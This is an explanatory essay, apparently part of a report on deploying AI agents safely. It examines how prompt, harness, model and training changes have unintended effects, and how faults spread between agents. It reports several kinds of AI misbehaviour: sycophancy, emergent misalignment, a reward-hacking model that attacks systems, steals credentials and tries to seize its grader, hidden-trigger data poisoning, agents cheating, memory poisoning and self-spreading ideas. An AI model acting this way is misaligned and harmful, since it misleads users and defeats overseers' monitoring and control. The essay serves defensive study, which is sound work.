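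Even an improvement can do damage this way. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to a small error in one of its inputs. When the input's owner corrects the error without telling anyone, the model's predictions get worse. The remedies they recommend include checking predictions separately for each slice of the data and keeping a frozen copy of an input until somebody has vetted the new version.

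Sculley and colleagues argue from experience at Google and don't count how often changes spread. Their slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is too strong if taken literally, because an edit that could affect everything may affect very little. But their reasoning also applies to agents, because a model reads its instructions, its tool descriptions and the customer's email together.

### GPT-4o and flattery

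On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of good advice. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

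OpenAI had tested the combined model in four ways:

- Automated tests with fixed questions generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a small trial, some users received the new version and seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model by hand. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off.

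OpenAI released the update anyway, because users in the trial had responded well and the testers' contrary view was only an impression. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal that had probably helped to cause the problem.

The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the new version for up to five days.

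OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for each change alone, so the interaction is likely but not proved. The case also suggests that retesting everything isn't always enough, because OpenAI did test the whole model, but its tests didn't measure what had changed.

### Three changes to Claude Code

For weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself.

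On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the screen look frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about it. Anthropic raised the default again on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce the computing needed to resume sessions. If a user came back after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted this reasoning again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The deletions also forced Anthropic's servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept ready, so the change seems to have increased computing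 use overall. This reprocessing probably explains why some users reached their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. The line was meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, a new and wordy model, but it also applied to users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It caused the 3% drop in both Opus models that was found only through ablation. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

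The tests missed these faults for several reasons. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to how the agent displayed its reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. A separate experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that employees were using different builds from the public, and that the original tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual complaints at first.

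The lower reasoning effort is weak evidence that a change affects more than it was meant to, because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence and Anthropic misjudged how much people would mind. The other two changes did have unintended effects. For the refund agent, the equivalent of the idle session might be a customer who replies after two weeks, which a test set of single emails would never include.

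### Old instructions in Grok

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that runs before its chatbot Grok answers posts on X. The update didn't change the language model, but it accidentally added eleven retired instructions to the text the model received. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

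*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's account, gives the rest of the timeline. xAI noticed the replies in the morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It used ablation to trace the behaviour to three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. Matching the tone is harmless in a thread about football, but it led Grok to join in when a thread was full of hate speech.

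xAI has an interest in blaming stray code rather than its own judgement, and someone there must have written those lines on purpose. But the explanation is specific, and xAI tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts that had triggered the replies. xAI also says it carefully tests each new model, first alone and then connected to Grok. That procedure offers little protection when the model stays the same but ordinary code changes its input.

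A much simpler check would have caught the fault. The refund company could save the exact text that the harness sends to the model for ten fixed cases and compare it before and after each release. Eleven extra lines would stand out, whatever the release was supposed to do. Safeguards need a similar check because they often sit in the same code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that routine code changes by OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in October 2026.

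### Training on one task and changing others

The evidence on training is more systematic, because researchers can train copies of a model on different data and compare them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve a model at one job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

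According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. So training on code alone can't explain it. One theory is that the model responds to the bad intent the examples imply, but researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

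Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a larger test. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting. GPT-4o showed the effect again. But only two of 12 open models showed it in each of two training runs, and those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each.

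They also found that the misalignment appeared late. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before its answers to unrelated questions got measurably worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

Early stopping can help, but a team that fine-tunes a model still has to test unrelated behaviour at each checkpoint to know when to stop. The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant decline, and with 720 answers per model, a small decline could go unnoticed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that early stopping removed emergent misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. It also describes three common remedies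 that reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared in response to particular cues, including entirely harmless prompts.

Other work in 2026 supports both sides. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a copy on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies showed almost no increase in misalignment. However, two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so a single score can hide a change from, say, flattery to deception.

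*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent correction reflected a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Minor features of the training data can evidently matter a lot, which makes the effect harder both to dismiss and to predict.

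These results suggest that fine-tuning a model on the refund company's best old replies would carry a low risk. An archive that included replies in which staff misled customers to make them go away would be more worrying, because those replies would resemble the insecure code.

### Cheating in training

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a bad habit learned on realistic tasks spreads. In this Anthropic experiment, the researchers trained a model they call Hacker-Opus in 80 flawed environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training, and reviewers had found that others were open to cheating. The researchers then placed Hacker-Opus in simulations based partly on real incidents, where another model made up the result of every tool call.

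Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack in the simulations. After the training, it attacked another organisation's systems in one simulation, even though it had described them as real. In a second, it stole credentials, moved through a cluster of computers and tried to take over the program that graded it. In a third, it attacked after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons.

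However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no reward to gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They add that it was very hard to tell from ordinary audits of its behaviour that anything was wrong.

Anthropic compared Hacker-Opus with the checkpoint it was trained from and with several public models. A stronger comparison would be a copy trained for as long on environments that didn't reward cheating, because it would separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extra training. Still, Anthropic had seen this pattern before. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly.

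The refund company can't inspect how its vendor trained a model, but it can use the finding about graders. If the agent will be shown its rate of closed cases, the company should test it with and without that figure, because a model that pays out $50 only when the figure is shown would look fine in a test that leaves it out.

### Clean data that brings out a hidden fault

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding harmless data to a harmless batch of training data made it harmful. People who review training data in batches assume this won't happen.

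Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts.

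More training doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained a copy on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took, it still never used German. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists and no others raised the rate to at most 4%. When they removed the names from every example, the effect disappeared.

Their explanation is that in the first batch, the number lists and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't separate their effects. The list format is the more prominent feature, and the model associates German with that. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so nobody notices. The added lists have the same format but no link to German, which leaves the name as the only feature that fits. The researchers express this in a simple formula:

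L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

L is the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the name. The number of poisoned examples is n, the number of clean ones is m, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to link the trait to the format, and c represents how hard it is to link the trait to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated examples instead leaves L at 3%, because q is 0.

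The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers took examples of cheating on small tasks and paired each with a prompt that asked for the cheating, a method developers use to stop it from spreading to other situations. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When cheating made up only 20% of the data and the rest was honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a tester who never used the special prompt would have missed the increase. The researchers used the worst point of each run, so all the trained models look somewhat worse than they would at the end of training.

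Unrelated data mostly had no such effect. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions left the rate of German at zero, and replacing the honest answers with maths problems left misalignment at 6.0%. However, a general instruction set called Alpaca raised misalignment to 9.7%. The language models were small and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so the experiment can't show how often this happens by accident. But it does show that a reviewer can correctly approve two batches and still get a bad model from training on both, so the final test has to cover the complete mixture.

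### Swapping the model or adding a tool

When a company switches to a new version of another developer's model, it gets all the effects of that version's training at once. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often different models cheat as agents. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rate as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

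Suppose one in 100 of the refund agent's cases, or 20 a day, offers a chance to cheat, for instance by closing the case without solving it. The agent would cheat about once a week at a rate of 0.8%, and about a dozen times a day at 62.8%. The scenarios probably don't resemble refund cases closely enough for either figure to be a reliable forecast, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Which model ranks best also depends on the test. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted planted instructions best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's separate test of cheating, but still had a cheating rate of 11%.

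Most companies upgrade to the next version from the same vendor, which may change less than switching vendors would. But one upgrade can improve some properties and worsen others. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring. A company that relied on a monitor reading that reasoning would have a weaker safeguard after the upgrade, even though the agent itself behaved better.

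Adding tools can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training for good behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but the training did not carry over reliably to tests in which the model acted as an agent. The refund agent has so far mainly read and drafted, so its record of polite, accurate drafts is limited evidence of how the same model will behave once it can pay people.

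### Changes that stay local

In ordinary experience, however, most edits do roughly what the people making them want. People rarely publish detailed accounts of prompt changes that worked, so the known cases make failures look much more common than they are.

The experiments also provide some direct evidence that effects can stay local. Ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models did not consistently show emergent misalignment, even though the researchers were trying to produce it. The copies that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers hardly changed. In most of Tank and Nama's comparisons, the overall score changed no more than chance could explain.

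A change can look contained if it is measured on too few tests. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares models that carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, with models that had clean fine-tuning. Accuracy barely differed on three general tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A team that ran only the three general tests would have reported that the change was contained.

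The strongest boundaries are outside the model. None of the three changes to Claude Code affected Anthropic's API, which other companies use to access the models directly. xAI reports that the July fault did not affect any other service built on Grok's models. The payment system's $200 limit is another such boundary.

This suggests that if a change alters the model's weights or any text it reads, the company should assume the change could affect any behaviour and rerun a broad set of cases. If a change affects only software beyond the model, such as the format of a receipt, engineers can trace its effects as they would for any other software change. The comparison of saved prompts that would have caught Grok's old instructions can sort most releases into these two groups, although a tool that starts returning different results also changes what the model reads.

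| Kind of change | What it can break unexpectedly | Evidence | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Honesty, resistance to planted instructions, ease of monitoring | Gray Swan's rates, from 0.8% to 62.8%; eWeek on GPT-6 Astra | Run both versions on the same old cases, including some that tempt the agent to cheat |
| New line in the prompt | Skill at the main task, also in models the line was not meant for | The 3% drop in Claude Code | Remove the line and rerun broad tests on every model in use |
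| Harness code | The instructions or history that the model receives | Grok's old instructions; Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Compare the exact text sent to the model, including in a resumed session |
| New tool or skill | Tasks that don't use it, and good behaviour learned in chats | Tank and Nama; Anthropic on Claude 4 | Rerun cases that don't need the tool, then cases that tempt the agent to misuse it |
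| New reward or target | Honesty towards users or graders | GPT-4o's flattery; Hacker-Opus | Test with the score visible and hidden, and have people read a sample of replies |
| New training data | Answers on unrelated subjects, or only after a certain cue | Betley and colleagues; Clarke and colleagues | Test the model trained on the full mixture, with prompts that resemble each batch |

None of these checks is complete, but they take little enough effort to run on every change, and most would have exposed at least one of the faults described here before release.

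### Counting the surprises

To find out how often changes have unintended effects, researchers would need a record of every change, including routine ones, made to several agents over about a year. Before each change, its author would write down which test results should change and which should stay the same. The researchers would then run the same broad set of tests several times on each version and count the results that changed unexpectedly.

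They would also need to include some false changes, in which the "new" version is identical to the old one. If the tests reported a surprise in 4% of these, a 5% rate among real changes would mean very little. And they would have to record the size of each surprise, because one failure like Grok's is worse than a hundred small dips in coding skill.

If prompt edits caused a serious surprise once in 1,000 changes, most companies could reasonably review what changed and run a short test. A rate of one in 20 would justify running the full set of tests every time. The rate may well differ between prompts, tools and models, which would also be useful to know. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this also works for ordinary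 changes, a team could focus its tests on the questions most at risk.

The refund company can start its own record of unintended effects with the next release. If its tests find none in 50 similar changes, the company can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than about 6% of such changes have an unintended effect the tests would detect.

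## Does a failure stay with one agent?

The refund agent won't be the only agent in the company. The $5,000 daily cap limits what it can pay out, but doesn't prevent a customer from getting a wrong letter because the bookkeeping and billing agents relied on a false record of a double charge. If faults spread like this, a blast radius calculated for one agent is too small.

Reviewing agents one at a time can miss how their limits add up. If twelve agents may each pay out $5,000 a day, a fault that reaches all of them can cost $60,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. OWASP lists cascading failures as a separate threat. A fault can also spread outside the organisation, as the malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems did. The size of the problem depends on how easily a fault passes from one agent to the next.

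### Four ways a fault can spread

In the simplest case, one agent accepts another's faulty output, as the bookkeeping agent does with the double charge. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if it repeats the claim or if its conclusion depends on it. The bookkeeping agent may post a correction that makes sense only if the double charge happened, without ever mentioning the charge. The corrected accounts then look like evidence to other agents, and a search for the claim's original wording would miss them.

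A fault can also reach agents through a shared memory or tool, without any messages between them. A false note that the refund agent saves would reach every agent that reads the same memory. Chu describes an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. A courier's system that wrongly reports every parcel as lost would mislead all the agents that consult it.

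Agents that run the same model can fail together without passing anything to each other, because each copy makes the same mistake on the same kind of input. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal version of the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the errors coincide.

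Retries can spread a failure even if no agent has false information. As an example of a risk to register, Khoo and colleagues describe an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated queries. Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If the model, the harness and the payment connector each try a failing call three times, one refund produces up to 27 requests. A payment system that was only slow may then stop working for everyone.

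### A simple model of spread

Suppose each faulty agent passes its output to k others, and each of them adopts the fault with probability p. The expected number of new faults from each faulty agent is then

R = kp

R is the average number of new faults that each fault causes. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases. The original fault causes R new ones on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

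With k = 5 and p = 0.1, R is 0.5 and the expected total is 2. The company then adds one channel, a shared notes file that seven more agents read, and this raises k to 12 and R to 1.2. Each round of new faults is now on average 20% larger than the last, so the fault can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach. No agent has become less careful, so p is still 0.1, and a reviewer who looked only at the notes file would find nothing wrong with it.

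The total rises steeply just below the threshold. With p at 0.1, it is 5 when k is 8, 10 when k is 9, and unlimited when k is 10. But many faults die out even when R is above 1. With k = 12 and p = 0.1, 28% of faults never reach a second agent, and about two-thirds eventually die out by themselves. A company that plants one test fault and watches it disappear therefore learns very little about R.

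The formula assumes that each agent decides independently whether to accept a fault, but agents that share a language model don't. Given the same text, they tend to all accept it or all reject it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 60 agents are connected and a false record has a 0.1 probability of fooling every copy of the model and otherwise fools none. With k = 5, the formula still gives an expected total of 2 affected agents, including the first. The true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9, and one fault in ten reaches all 60 agents. The average value of p doesn't show that a few messages fool every copy.

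More links don't always raise R. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove that if a sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, R stays the same however many there are. That assumption doesn't seem to fit a notes file, because adding a reader doesn't reduce what the others can read.

### How far faults spread in experiments

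Most experiments on real models use a handful of agents. In six common frameworks for connecting agents, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Niu and colleagues gave six copies of grok-4.3 a set of 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers, and had one copy assert the wrong answer. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, and used an automated search to find versions that spread well.

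| Experiment | Agents | Connections | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, error starts with the first or central agent | 3 or 4 | Chain, star, or everyone to everyone | All agents in five frameworks, 89% on average in the sixth |
| Xie and colleagues, error starts with an ordinary worker | 4 | Star | 10% in one framework, 16% in another |
| Niu and colleagues | 6 | 2, 4 or 5 neighbours each | 0.667, 1.333 or 1.667 new faults from the first agent |
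| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Pairs that meet briefly | Chain | 55% per meeting if the idea is in the agent's standing instructions, 17% if it is in another file |

The star results show that how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In a star, a central agent directs workers who mostly don't read one another's messages, so the central agent has to accept a worker's error before it can spread further. The refund agent is near the edge of the company's network as long as only the bookkeeping agent reads its records. If the refund agent later starts assigning cases to other agents, it moves to the centre, even though its power to pay people hasn't changed.

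The 100% figures are less alarming than they look, because the first agent had the error in its own instructions and so had good reason to treat it as settled. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely corrupted the final result, though in one framework it did so in 47% of runs on one kind of task. When they reworded the claim to look authoritative, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in most settings. Evidently, p depends heavily on how credible a claim looks. This makes honest mistakes a concern, because a false refund record in the standard format looks as credible as a true one.

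The results in Niu and colleagues' experiment equal kp because the design fixed p at one-third. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own evidence and the false report were, and the report ranked above the evidence of two of the six agents. The model followed this ranking in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but can't show how gullible agents are. Even with R at 1.667, the fault stopped after reaching a third of the other agents on average, because the rest had better evidence and would never accept it. An R above 1 therefore means that a fault can grow, but it may still not reach every agent.

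Papadopoulos and colleagues put the same threshold another way: an idea tends to spread if each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at each meeting. At 55%, two meetings are enough, and at 17% it takes six. The 55% rate applied when agents had saved the idea in a file that they could edit and that the harness loads into their instructions at the start of every session. The refund company can remove that route by making the file read-only.

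These rates are for ideas that a search had selected because they spread well, so ordinary errors should spread less. The rates depended heavily on the model. In teams of six coding agents, a harmful ideology took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not in GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Yet GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas that asked for a specific action. Newer models have replaced most of these. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, and agents with work to do often failed to pass the idea on.

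Larger populations have given conflicting results. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulation of up to one million agents in which a single planted image reached almost all of them through chats between pairs. But when Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts at self-spreading ideas, none of them very successful. They also failed to evolve an idea that spread through posts alone on their own copy of such a network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message.

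### Agents that catch each other's errors

Many people connect agents so that one will notice another's mistakes. The best evidence that this works comes from *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which ran three Qwen models in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when a factual error reached only one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when the same kind of error was in the input that all the agents shared.

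The smaller drop may be partly because the final answer didn't depend much on the agent with the error. But the gap is wide, which suggests that a group can absorb one member's mistake but not one that every member starts from. Even the largest of the three models, which was the most accurate in every arrangement without errors, lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

Corrections can also spread between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to some agents' instructions, which made those agents almost completely immune, even to versions that the search had developed to get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the other agent to delete the idea from its files. Cutting links between agents to stop faults from spreading would also stop these corrections.

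Niu and colleagues calculate how the two effects compete. If each agent is right 65% of the time and they err independently, an agent needs 16 neighbours' opinions besides its own for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In their illustration, each link exposes a neighbour to the false claim 0.12 times on average. With 16 links, R is 0.64 if agents accept a third of the false claims that reach them, and 1.28 if they accept two-thirds. In the second case, a network with enough links for 90% accuracy has too many to keep R below 1. The calculation overstates the accuracy of voting among copies of one model, because their errors aren't independent.

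The evidence against relying on agents to check each other is also strong. Several of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested included a reviewer, which failed to stop the planted error. Asking each agent to check its own message before sending it kept a false claim out of the final result in only 32% of runs. Their fitted model also suggests that agents almost never recover by themselves, since in the attack runs they dropped a claim they had adopted at a rate of 2% or less per step.

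These findings are compatible if an agent catches an error mainly when it has separate evidence. A bookkeeping agent can discover that the double charge never happened if it compares each refund with the payment system's log, but not if it reads only the refund agent's note, however capable its model is. If so, adding a reviewer helps much less than giving an existing agent its own source of facts.

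### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Conventional software provides a clear record of a fault spreading through a shared channel. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for a large number of websites, and much of it failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) gives the sequence in its postmortem:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables they could already reach indirectly.
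2. An existing query didn't specify which database it meant, so it began to return duplicate rows.
3. Another program used the results to build a file for a machine-learning system that distinguishes bots from people. The file doubled in size.
4. Cloudflare's software sent the file to every machine in the network, as it did every few minutes.
5. The traffic software on those machines accepted at most 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed.

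Core traffic was largely back by 14:30 and everything else by 17:06. As with the compiler that overwrote the billing file, nobody had edited the query that went wrong.

The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, which is normally good practice, but the file it affected went to the whole network at once. In the simple model, k was therefore the whole network and p was close to 1. A staged release limits a failure only until the next point where output goes to many recipients. If the refund agent's new version handles 1% of cases but writes to a memory that every agent reads, every agent is exposed to its mistakes.

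The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to go down at the same time.

For customers on an older version of the traffic software, nothing crashed, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the customer dashboard for most of another hour. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as users' input and to add more switches for turning features off everywhere. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

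### Ways to contain a fault, and their costs

A circuit breaker is software that counts failures on a connection, cuts the connection when there are too many, and later lets a trial request through. If half of all refund requests fail within a minute, the breaker might hold every refund for five minutes, which also ends the 27-fold retries. Customers then have to wait, sometimes because of a false alarm. An ordinary breaker also reacts only to failures it can detect, which don't include a false record of a double charge.

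Xie and colleagues built a breaker for claims. It splits each message into single statements, compares them with statements already confirmed, and returns any contradiction to the sender. If a statement still fails after a fixed number of retries, the breaker drops it. This kept false claims out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the setting. The fastest setting took 150 seconds and about 21,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per safe result, and the strictest took 218 seconds and 58,000 tokens. Self-checking took 92 seconds and 13,000 tokens.

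Blocking was essential. With detection on but blocking removed, the system kept false claims out in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. Two rival defences stopped most false claims, but they blocked so much that they produced a safe, usable result in only 11% and 16% of runs.

Isolated cells limit the number of agents a fault can reach. The company could divide its customers among ten cells, each with its own agents, memory and queue, so that a fault in one cell affects 200 cases a day instead of 2,000. But it would then have ten systems to run and watch, and an agent in one cell wouldn't see that the same fraudster had made a claim in another. The company would also have to release new models and prompts to one cell at a time, or a bad release will break all ten at once.

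Rate limits on messages between agents give people longer to react, but they don't lower R if every message eventually arrives. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also lists a limit on how many recipients a message can reach, which lowers k. Either limit delays legitimate work when it is most urgent, such as the morning after a courier strike.

Using different models is meant to keep agents from failing in the same way. Suppose two different models check each record, and each misses 10% of the false ones. If they failed independently, 1% of false records would get past both. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% would. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so a company that measures variety by counting its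 suppliers will overestimate it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The study measures error by subtracting the actual outcome from each forecast, so two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which is better for this purpose. Using different models also costs money, because the company has to write prompts and run tests for each one. It may also have to accept a less safe model to get a different one.

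### Tracing faults in working systems

Researchers planted nearly all the faults in these experiments, so the results can't show how often ordinary faults spread. To measure that, researchers would need months of logs from many groups of agents in real use. For each fault, they would count the agents that received it, relied on it, rejected it and corrected it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) similarly records both recovery and amplification in 500 runs of two- and three-agent chains. Niu and colleagues recommend using false claims that arise naturally, comparing networks with the same number of links, and measuring accuracy and spread in the same system.

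The researchers should publish the distribution of how many agents each fault reaches, not just the average. If 99 faults stay with one agent and one reaches 60, the average is 1.59 agents, which looks harmless. A company could reasonably review its agents one at a time and put a shared cap on their combined spending if even the largest cascades reached only two or three agents. But if rare faults reached nearly every agent, it would have to work out the blast radius for the whole group whenever it changed one of them.

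The refund company could run a small test in a copy of its systems. It could plant 20 false records, such as a double charge on an invented order, and record which agents act on each one. It could then disconnect the shared notes file and repeat the test. It may not need to try every arrangement of agents. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, using about 100 examples per agent, and combined the results along the paths between agents to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects.
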